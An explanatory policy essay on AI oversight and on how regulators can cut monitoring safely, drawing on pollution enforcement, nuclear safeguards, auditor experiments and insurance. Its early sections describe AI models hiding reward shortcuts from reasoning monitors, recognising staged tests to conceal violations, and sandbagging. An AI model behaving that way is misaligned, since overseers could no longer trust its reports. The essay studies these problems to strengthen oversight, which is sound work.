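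Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. They are unsure about each one but expect an overall decline unless developers act. These views are compatible because if twenty independent problems each had a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 88 percent. The real problems are not independent, since a single change in how companies build models could cause several of them, so this figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. The study's ratings are also judgements, in which "likely" means a 55 to 75 percent chance that a problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research.

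Existing oversight methods still work well for today's systems, according to UK AISI's summary *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* It adds that developers do not routinely track many of the properties that make these methods work, so some loss of effectiveness could go unnoticed. If a model's reasoning stopped reflecting what the model does, a monitor that reads the reasoning would still produce reports, and those reports would probably contain fewer problems.

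Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 40 of 100 training tasks, getting a good score without doing the task properly, and mentions 30 of them in its reasoning. The developer penalises shortcuts but also penalises what the model writes about them. Afterwards the model takes 35 shortcuts and mentions only 10. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a fall of two-thirds, although the total fell only from 40 to 35.

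Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning is therefore risky. Like the drivers in Ottawa, who slowed down where there was a camera, the model in the example mainly changed the behaviour the developer could see. AI training is a harder case, because the developer may need the same reasoning both to correct the model and to check whether the correction worked.

The experts disagree about whether AI designs that reason internally, instead of in readable text, will take over. If they did, overseers would have to rely more on watching what a system does and blocking or reversing suspicious actions, and the experts are divided on whether that would prevent serious harm. They also disagree about honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. A model that passes may be trustworthy, or it may have noticed that the situation was staged. Training models to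 be honest raises a similar doubt, because a model could learn to confess only in circumstances that resemble its training.

Methods that look inside a model might eventually settle some of this, since they do not depend on what the model writes. Companies already use some simple ones in their products, but Taylor and colleagues consider the more advanced ones too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. They recommend that developers measure and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on, preserve those properties when designing new systems, and invest in replacements before they need them. Measuring and reporting changes probably takes the fewest resources, and it would at least make a decline visible.

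Automation could also improve oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI agents leave far more detailed logs than human researchers, and that a company can monitor agents continuously, which human staff would not accept. AI tools don't get bored, and they may read those logs better or more cheaply than people can. So the quantity of monitoring will probably rise, even if each source becomes less informative. A company that reported only the quantity, such as the percentage of agent actions it monitors, could show steady progress while detecting less.

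### Telling learning from weakening

Regulators and companies have to revise their rules because the first versions are usually wrong in places. Keeping an old test can also weaken oversight. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge that the company can run, so passing no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from one that is only well informed. Laboratory trials provide more information, but they take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A company that had kept its 2023 tests unchanged would have a perfect record of running them but would learn very little from the results.

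The timing of a revision helps a little in judging it. Anthropic removed the research threshold just as it was having difficulty saying that its models fell below that threshold, and it narrowed its security standard in the month it first applied the standard to a model. This timing looks suspicious, but it is weak evidence because people also discover a rule's faults when they first have to use it.

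A better test is to keep applying the old rule for a while and publish the results under both rules. Anthropic could report whether each new model would have crossed the research threshold that version 3.0 removed. Readers could then see whether the old threshold was badly drawn and gave absurd results, or gave sensible results that were burdensome to act on. The FAA did something similar with its alternate weeks, and it had the comparison before it gave up its own checks. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval without publishing any comparison of hurried and unhurried tests.

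The overall direction of a company's revisions is more informative than any single revision. A company that is learning should find some of its rules too lax and others too strict, so it should tighten some and loosen others. Anthropic's record is mixed. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company also built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, compared it with the work of outside bug hunters, and declared the goal complete almost three months early. But Anthropic judged that result itself. It is easier to have confidence in changes that gave outsiders or the trust more access than in those that left the company to assess its own work, though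 credible outside audits would narrow that gap.

Monitoring tools need a different kind of test, because they can stop working without anyone noticing. Developers can plant known violations, as employers do to keep reviewers alert, and record how many the tool finds. Suppose a monitor finds 80 of 100 planted violations one year and flags 40 real ones. The next year it finds only 50 of 100 planted violations and flags 25 real ones. The company reports a 38 percent fall in violations, but dividing by the detection rates gives about 50 real violations in both years (40 ÷ 0.8 and 25 ÷ 0.5). The reported fall therefore comes from a weaker monitor rather than better behavior by the model.

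The correction works only if the planted cases resemble real ones and the model cannot tell them apart. A model that recognised the planted violations as a test might make them easy to find while concealing its own violations. The detection rate would stay at 80 percent, and the company would conclude that the model had improved. Developers would need a separate estimate of how often a model recognises a test, and they should trust the detection rate less as that estimate rises.

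## How much monitoring to keep when nearly everyone complies

A regulator that has measured how many violations its checks catch can work out how many checks it needs, which may be fewer than it does now. For decades, economists have studied one way to reduce checks, which is to check firms with clean records less often and firms with bad records more often.

### Checking firms according to their record

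In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why most American factories obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were low. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It seldom inspects firms in the first group, but moves any it catches violating the rules into the second, where inspections are more frequent and fines are higher. A firm can leave the second group only after an inspection finds it complying.

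Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with these numbers:

| | Light group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection in each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| If an inspection finds a violation | Firm moves to the strict group | Firm stays |
| If an inspection finds compliance | Firm stays | 90% chance of moving to the light group |

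Suppose compliance costs a firm 200 per period. The expected fine in the strict group is 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate. But complying also gives it a 45 percent chance (0.5 × 0.9) of moving to the light group, where violating costs it only 10 on average. If the firm values next period's money at 90 percent of this period's, that chance is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × (150 − 10) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 202. Complying is therefore worthwhile if it costs no more than about 352, which is the 202 plus the expected fine of 150.

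Once in the light group, the same firm violates until an inspector catches it. It leaves the light group with probability 0.2 in each period and the strict group with probability 0.45, so it spends 0.2/(0.2 + 0.45) of its time in the strict group. It therefore complies about 31 percent of the time.

Overall compliance can still be high if most firms find the rule cheap to follow. Suppose that, out of a hundred firms, ninety can comply for 7 each and ten for 200 each. The ninety always comply because the expected fine of 10 in the light group exceeds their cost. About three of the other ten comply at any one time, so the regulator gets 93 percent compliance from about 21 inspections per period. To make all hundred comply without knowing which ten have the high cost, it would have to apply the 300 fine to any violator and inspect two-thirds of the firms, which takes 67 inspections.

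The 114 students in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment followed the model loosely. With a compliance cost of 200, 11 percent complied in the light group, where theory predicts none, and 63 percent complied in the strict group, where theory predicts all. These deviations roughly cancel out, so a firm would comply about 31 percent of the time in the long run, close to the theoretical prediction.

The EPA uses a similar system for air pollution. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2019), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, followed about 116,000 plants from 2007 to 2013. In an average quarter, regulators inspected 8.5 percent of compliant plants, 23.4 percent of ordinary violators and 39.6 percent of "high priority" violators, which must fix every outstanding violation to leave that status. Plants complied 95.7 percent of the time, although that figure relies partly on their own reports.

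In the version published in 2020, Blundell and colleagues estimated what would happen if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To hold the damage constant, fines would have to rise by 519 percent. These figures come from a model of how plants decide to invest, since the EPA never tried this change.

Plants with clean records could still expect an inspection about once every three years, and because there were so many of them, they received roughly 86 percent of all inspections. Shimshack and Ward (2018) give a reason to keep up the threat of sanctions against such firms: regulators seldom have to carry it out. In their study of the Clean Water Act, an extra sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. Those firms were no more sensitive to punishment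 than the rest, but threatening them took fewer enforcement resources.

### When a good record should not earn fewer checks

Record-based enforcement saves inspections by tolerating some violations. In the hundred-firm example, it saves 46 inspections per period and leaves about seven firms in violation. If an inspection costs $1 million, the regulator saves about $6.6 million for each violation it tolerates. That saving justifies tolerating a late report or a small leak, but not a violation that carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 billion disaster, an average loss of $50 million.

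Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, proves that the saving disappears if the regulator wants full compliance. A firm that always complies never enters the strict group, so the threat of being moved there gives it no extra reason to comply. The regulator has to inspect the light group often enough to deter violations there, just as it would with only one group. Friesen expects regulators to want full or nearly full compliance for toxic substances, and the same would apply to an AI developer's safeguards against helping someone make a biological weapon.

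Harsher punishment can do better than Harrington's two groups. In *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, Solan and Zhao (2017) study an inspector who can check only one of two firms in each period. A violator gains 1 if unchecked and loses 0.7 if caught. Deterring a short-sighted firm takes a 59 percent chance of inspection, and the inspector cannot give both firms that chance at once. If both firms violated in every period, the total would be 20 violations, with later ones counted for less. A scheme with a third group, where the inspector checks a firm forever, reduces the total to about 7.5. Solan and Zhao's own scheme reduces it to 0.36 by gradually easing checks on firms found complying and permanently checking any firm caught violating.

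But they also prove that no scheme reaches zero. Theirs works by promising a well-behaved firm an occasional period without inspection, in which it can violate safely. A regulator could not sensibly offer that reward to an AI developer about to release a dangerous model. Permanent punishment also requires inspectors who never accuse an innocent firm. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors occasionally make false accusations, every firm eventually ends up in the permanently punished group, and the regulator is then inspecting all of them every period.

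### What clean audits prove

Before a regulator eases its checks, it needs to know how common violations could be without its noticing. If a share *q* of cases break the rule, the chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *q* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean checks, 3/*n* is therefore the approximate 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the checks would have found a violation at least 95 percent of the time.

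After 300 clean checks, the violation rate could still be as high as 1 percent. If a check catches only a share *d* of the violations it examines, the upper bound after *n* clean checks is 3/(*nd*).

| Clean random checks | Checks catch every violation | Checks catch half | Checks catch one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

The regulator with sixty clean audits can rule out a violation rate much above 5 percent if its auditors catch every violation, but only a rate above 10 percent if they miss half. If they cannot detect some kind of violation, such as a model deliberately underperforming on a test, no number of clean audits can show that its rate is low.

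The detection rate is an estimate. An auditor who finds all ten planted violations could still have a true detection rate as low as 74 percent, because an auditor with that rate would find all ten about 5 percent of the time. Planting more violations narrows the range of plausible rates.

All these bounds describe behaviour under the current level of checking. A regulator can learn what happens with less checking only by reducing it for a randomly chosen part of the industry's activity, then examining that part as thoroughly as the rest.

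### Sampling inside a developer

The rule of three is almost useless for AI developers because there are so few of them. If a regulator audits five developers and finds no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 45 percent, and with ten developers it is 26 percent. These bounds estimate violations among companies the regulator hasn't audited, so they don't help a regulator that has audited every frontier developer and needs to know what its auditors missed inside each one. Auditing the same five companies every year for five years does not produce 25 independent results, because the same managers and the same gaps in the audit may affect the results every year.

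Inside a company there is much more to sample. Suppose a developer carries out 10,000 training runs in a year, most of them small experiments, and auditors check 300 at random. If all 300 are clean and the auditors miss nothing, then probably no more than about 1 percent of the year's runs, or 100, broke the rules. The same method works for deployments and for an AI agent's logged actions.

The auditors have to draw the sample themselves from a complete list. A developer could leave a forbidden run off the list, so the auditors should compare it with records that are harder to falsify, such as how much computing power the company used. They also have to allow for violations that occur in clusters. If a careless team breaks the rule throughout its project, checking 3,000 logged actions from 30 projects is closer to checking 30 independent cases than 3,000. The upper bound is then about 10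 percent of projects.

Sampling suits frequent events that do limited harm. To show that an agent takes a catastrophic action less than once in a million actions, auditors would need 3 million clean checks, which only an automated monitor could carry out. If a developer trains only three or four major models a year, the regulator should check all of them.

### Nuclear inspections after a good record

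The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a formal procedure for easing inspections. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency verifies it. Most have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places. If the agency finds no sign that a country has diverted declared material or hidden any, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material "remained in peaceful activities". The IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 countries in 2024. JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency, counts 71 of them under "integrated safeguards", which allow fewer routine inspections.

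The reduction makes sense because the agency has also looked for secret plants that could extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The fuel is of little use for a bomb without such a plant, so the agency can inspect it less often if it is confident that none exists. The agency still analyses information from other sources and can visit undeclared sites.

The agency's analysts also list the routes by which a country could obtain material for a weapon if it changed its mind, and estimate how long each would take, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Routes that take less than two years, or that use highly enriched uranium or plutonium, get more inspections, so two countries with equally clean records can be treated differently. By mid-2025 the agency had applied a revised version of this method to 45 countries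 with the broader conclusion. Almost all could expect as many field checks as before or fewer, while a few needed slightly more.

A country has to earn the conclusion again every year and can lose it without doing anything wrong. The EU (2026) told the agency's board in June that Ukraine had again not received it, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of its material. The inspectors had found nothing that suggested a weapons programme. The agency no longer draws any conclusion at all for countries that still have an old type of agreement that suspends most reporting and inspections.

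An AI regulator could copy both features. A developer whose next model may be able to design a pathogen would get more checks than a developer years behind, even if both had perfect records. A developer that stopped giving evaluators access would immediately lose its lighter monitoring, even if no one had proved a violation. The comparison is weaker on measurement, because inspectors can weigh uranium but have no equally direct way to measure a model's dangerous abilities.

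### Making missing data expensive

Losing access to monitoring data matters less if the loss is expensive for the regulated company. The US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, requires power plants to surrender an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. Instruments in the chimneys measure the gas continuously. When an instrument fails, the plant has to fill the gap with a substitute value, which federal rules set higher the more often its data are missing, so the plant has to surrender more allowances.

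| Share of hours with valid data | Substitute value in a long gap |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | At least the 90th percentile of recent readings |
| 90% to 95% | At least the 95th percentile |
| 80% to 90% | The highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | The highest level the plant could produce |

For short gaps, a plant with good data can use the average of the readings on either side. Suppose a plant normally emits 1 ton an hour, its highest recent reading is 1.5 tons and its maximum is 3. If its instrument fails for 100 hours, it has to surrender 150 allowances when 85 percent of its data are valid, and 300 when less than 80 percent are. Switching off the instrument would save money only if the plant were emitting more than the rate used to fill the gap. There was no such penalty when the local air monitors stopped reporting on days with bad air.

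For AI, auditors could count every missing log as a violation. If they ask for 300 randomly chosen records and the developer cannot produce six, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 1 percent to about 4 percent, which may be too high to qualify for fewer checks. This would give the developer a reason to fix its logging before an audit. The method is cruder than the one for power plants, because a chimney has a maximum output but there is no limit on what a missing log might have shown. Where one hidden action could be catastrophic, the regulator should require the developer to halt the system until logging resumes.

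### Why restoring compliance may take more than keeping it

If a regulator cuts checks too far, returning to the old level may not repair the damage. Polyak and Zdyrski (2026) give a reason to think so in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*. They model the American drug industry as three populations (firms, regulators and the public) whose members gradually shift to whichever behaviour has the higher payoff. Compliant firms receive a subsidy when regulators are active, and violators pay a fine.

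Polyak and Zdyrski run the model once starting with 95 percent of firms complying and once starting with 5 percent. Starting from 95 percent, a subsidy of 0.325 is enough for more than 90 percent of firms to comply after 150 periods. Starting from 5 percent, it takes a subsidy of 0.35, about 8 percent more. Below 0.30, compliance collapses from either start.

The difference comes from the speed of recovery. In the model, firms switch to compliance faster when there are more compliant firms to copy. The logarithm of the odds of compliance, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), grows at a rate equal to the payoff advantage of complying. Going from 5 to 90 percent compliance raises it by about 5.1, which takes 51 periods if the advantage is 0.1 and 26 if it is 0.2. An industry that already complies does not need this recovery period. A larger subsidy mainly speeds up recovery, and Polyak and Zdyrski say explicitly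 that the model does not have two stable states.

The 8 percent figure is no guide to policy. A period in the model is roughly a year, so the comparison covers a century and a half. Polyak and Zdyrski also fitted eight constants to eight observations, and four of the fitted values were at the limits of the ranges they had allowed.

How firms decide whether to comply determines whether compliance is harder to restore than to maintain. If each firm only compares its gain from breaking the rules with the expected fine under random inspections, the inspection rate that maintains compliance is also enough to restore it. Ottawa's drivers reacted to the end of speed cameras within a week, which suggests that they were not waiting to copy one another.

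The asymmetry returns, and can be much larger, if a fixed number of investigators has to deal with all the violators. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) finds that when an agency has to set its resources in advance, the same resources can lead to several equilibria. In an invented example, a hundred firms can each gain 2 by violating a rule and face a fine of 20 if pursued. The agency learns from tips who the violators are, but can pursue only five cases a year. If three firms violate, all three pay the fine and lose more than they gained. If all hundred violate, each has a 5 percent chance of paying, which makes the expected fine 1, so they keep violating. Deterring them would then take more than ten cases a year, but when everyone else complies, the ability to pursue one case is enough to deter a lone violator.

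This second mechanism fits AI better than slow copying does. Investigating a frontier developer takes scarce specialists. A regulator with one team could deter a single developer but might fail to deter five that break the rules in the same month, because each would have only a one-in-five chance of being investigated. The regulator would then need more teams, or a fine more than five times the gain from violating.

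### A procedure for reducing checks

These results suggest a way to decide on a cut in monitoring. Suppose a developer has to run a safety test before each of the 5,000 product updates it makes in a year. Auditors now check 2,500 of these updates, and planted violations show that they catch half of the skipped tests.

1. *Separate out the catastrophic cases.* If one skipped test could lead to a disaster, a clean record earns no reduction. The regulator may replace a check with another that performs at least as well in a direct comparison, but it does not leave the case unchecked.
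2. *Require enough evidence.* The regulator sets the highest violation rate it can tolerate, here 1 percent. With a detection rate of one half, that takes 600 clean random checks. The 2,500 clean checks of the past year put the bound at about 0.24 percent, so the developer qualifies.
3. *Set a minimum rate.* Checks have to remain frequent enough both to deter violations and to reveal them. If skipping a test saves $20,000 and getting caught costs $200,000, the threshold for deterrence is 10 percent with perfect checks and 20 percent with checks that miss half. The developer therefore needs just over 1,000 checks a year, which is also more than the 600 needed to keep the bound at 1 percent.
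4. *Try the cut first.* The regulator picks half of the product teams at random, tells them about the lower rate, and after six months examines the stored records of both halves equally thoroughly. A developer that wants lighter checks will be on its best behaviour during the trial, as Boeing had reason to be, so a good result does not remove the need for a minimum rate.
5. *Write down what restores the checks.* The reduction should also expire after a year unless the regulator renews it on new evidence.

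The triggers for restoring full checks need some calibration, because a single minor violation is weak evidence of a wider problem. If a regulator runs 1,000 checks a year and catches half of all violations, a developer that skips one test in a thousand has a 39 percent chance of at least one finding that year. Restoring full checks each time would soon draw complaints that the reduction was meaningless. If the trigger were three findings in a year, this developer would set it off in only 1.4 percent of years, while a developer that skipped one test in a hundred would set it off in 88 percent.

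| Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| One serious violation | Full checks on everything the developer does under the rule |
| Three minor violations in a year | Full checks on that type of update |
| More than 2% of sampled records missing | Missing records count as violations, with full checks until the gap closes |
| Auditors find fewer planted violations | More checks, to make up for the lower detection rate |
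| A new model, or loss of access for evaluators | The old record no longer counts |

The new-model trigger also makes it harder for a developer to save up a good record for an important release.

Restoring the checks must not depend on a new vote or a new budget, since the regulator may need them just when the developer is lobbying hardest against them. The law can set the higher rate in advance and require the developer to pay for it. The regulator must also be able to carry out the extra 1,500 checks at short notice, either by reassigning trained staff from other work or by keeping auditors on contract. If several developers could set off the triggers at the same time, it needs enough staff or auditors to handle all the cases.

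## Auditors, insurers and whistleblowers

A rule that automatically restores full checks is useless if the regulator no longer has the staff to do them. Private auditors, insurers and a company's own employees could keep checking in the meantime. Each has a different reason to look for problems, and each can lose that reason. The best evidence on auditors comes from factories in western India.

### Honest audits in Gujarat

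In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections were not working. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

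Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution board. They took 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
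2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the engineers also visited a sample of these plants without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported 7 percent of the plants above the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. The auditors had placed 73 percent just under the limit, while the engineers found 19 percent there. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

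The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so better auditors don't explain the change. Six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants under the new rules.

However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because of how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

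Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe if nobody back-checked the work, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not assigned at random.

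Gujarat kept the cheaper parts of the experiment. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the board's software has assigned auditors at random since 2015, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. The board also fixed the fees. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that on-site back-checks had not started four years later, and officials were reviewing the audit reports themselves. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have delayed the back-checks. Without them, the board would have struggled to notice if auditors had started inventing readings again.

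India's 2025 national audit rules also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will still need pooled fees and repeat audits.

### How Chinese cities won over their monitors

An auditor may not stay independent for long, even if the polluter doesn't choose it. City leaders in China are judged partly on air quality, and some officials improved their figures by spraying water near the sensors or stuffing gauze into them. In 2016 the central government hired six private companies to run nearly 1,500 monitoring stations. It chose the companies by tender, assigned each one a group of cities across several provinces, and paid them itself.

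The cities could still offer these companies other work, such as running extra monitoring stations in industrial zones. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examined 431 such contracts from 2015 to 2018. Before the reform, a city and a company that did business with each other at some point in those years had a 12.5 percent chance of signing a contract in any given quarter. After the reform, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the company that ran the city's monitors than for the other five.

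After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3 to 5 percent less pollution, while satellite readings of the same areas showed no significant change. Cities also penalised fewer factories within 15 km of a station, compared with factories 30 to 45 km away. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that, in the more polluted cities, these arrangements cancelled out 65 to 130 percent of the improvement that real-time monitoring brought elsewhere.

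Nobody has produced a written deal, and the cities that signed contracts were not a random sample. But reported pollution did not fall before the signing, as it should have if companies had won contracts as a reward for already reporting flattering figures. The timing of political careers also points to a deliberate exchange. Fisman and colleagues found that contracts rose only in cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger at the 2018 National People's Congress, and so still eligible for promotion.

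The central government could have barred the companies from other work in the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues suspect that such a ban would have discouraged companies from bidding for the monitoring contracts.

### Who will hire the auditors in Illinois

From 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois will choose and hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants used to do. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety, report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and explain each deviation. The developer must hand over all material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

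Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An investigator could therefore go back to the full report after an accident and find out what the auditor missed.

Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent a developer from buying a favourable report outright, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. It could also offer other work, as the Chinese cities did, such as a consulting contract or a job for the lead auditor. How well the law prevents this will depend on what the state counts as a financial interest. The pressure on auditors could be considerable. Tech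 Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many organisations that assess AI are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

The audits test whether companies follow their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Even an honest auditor can therefore pass a developer that has openly loosened its safety framework.

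Illinois could borrow from Gujarat by pooling audit fees and assigning the auditors itself. Yearly random assignment would work badly if each new auditor needed months to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such markets. Back-checks would be easier to add. Suppose an auditor reports the results of 50 safety tests but never properly ran five of them. A state team that repeated ten of the 50 at random would have a 69 percent chance of including at least one of those five. Repeating ten tests would require far fewer experts than a full audit, though the developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available.

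### Licensed verifiers

Several proposals would have the government license auditors, usually called independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending to retain one for continuous assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* estimates that this would cover about five companies. The bill would also stop states from passing new audit laws for frontier developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court.

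Supporters of private verifiers argue that private experts understand AI better than officials do and can update their standards faster. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, replies in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that developers would still choose and pay the verifiers. He compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated. A government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but Weil thinks that spotting leniency takes the same expertise that governments lack, which was the reason for using private verifiers.

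This objection goes a little too far. Gujarat's pollution board was short of staff, yet a few engineering colleges could expose false readings by repeating a fifth of them. A regulator needs some experts to do this, but not enough to inspect every company. Even Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification, doubts that competition suits every case. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary checks for lesser harms.

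Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied auditing in nine industries and recommended that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models. Private auditors could audit company governance and security under public supervision. This division would protect the most important tests from commercial pressure, but it might require hundreds of public employees in the United States or the EU, which would leave it vulnerable to cuts at the public agency.

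### Why an insurer keeps looking

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer who misjudges a developer's safety loses money. Suppose an insurer covers an accident that would cost $1 billion and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. Its expected payout is $20 million a year. If $3 million of monitoring halves the risk, the expected payout falls by $10 million a year, and this saving is as large in the tenth year without an accident as in the first. The insurer resembles an auditor on a vigilant incentive, who loses money after missing a problem, except that victims have their own reason to expose what the insurer missed.

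The insurer can also set conditions. It could refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed a security flaw, or reassess the risk before a major training run. Weil notes that insurers in other industries already reassess risk when a client's activities change. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, and it could do both without judging an AI model.

An insurer has less incentive to pay for monitoring if it takes a clean record to mean that the risk has gone. Suppose it thinks the annual risk of an accident is equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.2 percent. The chance of five years without an accident is 90 percent at the higher risk and 99 percent at the lower one, so five such years should raise the insurer's confidence in the lower figure only from 50 to about 52 percent. But a rival that treats the clean record as proof of the lower risk can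 offer a lower premium and win the client. At a risk of 0.2 percent, halving the risk would save only $1 million, so an insurer that believed this figure would stop paying $3 million for monitoring.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, sees it as an advantage that insurers will spend less on managing AI risks if these prove negligible. Spending less would be warranted if insurers could tell negligible risks from rare ones, but a few years without serious incidents are not enough to do that. New models help a little, because a good insurer would reassess the developer when one is released instead of relying on the record of its older systems.

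### What insurers cannot price or pay

Insurers have few past AI losses from which to calculate a premium. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, says every new technology starts this way. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Insurers can also learn about AI by attacking a system and seeing what fails, which nobody can do cheaply with a reactor. Trout worries more about the speed of change, since insurers may learn little about next year's models from last year's losses.

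Many insurers seem unconvinced. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI systems' mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers often cannot see which models their clients use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk without making clients reduce it. Trout is more optimistic about cyber insurers, who now scan clients' systems continuously and insist on certain security controls. An insurer of a frontier AI developer would need similar access to the developer's systems.

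The largest losses are harder to address through insurance because the insurer pays only part of them. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The public's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but an insurer that can pay at most $10 billion has an expected loss of $10 million a year. Monitoring that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would cut the public's expected loss by $500 million a year but the insurer's by only $5 million, so the insurer would not buy it.

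Weil accepts that insurance cannot cover such disasters and wants public oversight to continue for them. He would also make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe at any one of them, as American nuclear operators do, and have courts award extra damages after near misses. He argues that precautions against insurable accidents, such as better containment and protection against theft, also make disasters less likely. Many do, but an insurer has less reason to pay for a test that is useful only against the worst cases, such as one that checks whether a model could help design a pathogen.

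An insurer can also save money without making anything safer. Trout describes how lawyers hired by cyber insurers sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because the findings could be used as evidence of negligence. This lowers the insurer's costs, but the client doesn't learn from the investigation. If courts rarely hold developers liable for harm, they also have little to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned California in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability.

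Trout's preferred remedy is a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together. Members would have a direct interest in each other's safety, as they do in the nuclear industry, where insurers use peer ratings to set premiums. A mutual would also face less pressure from competing insurers to cut premiums after a period with few claims, although its members might vote to cut them.

### Employees who report violations

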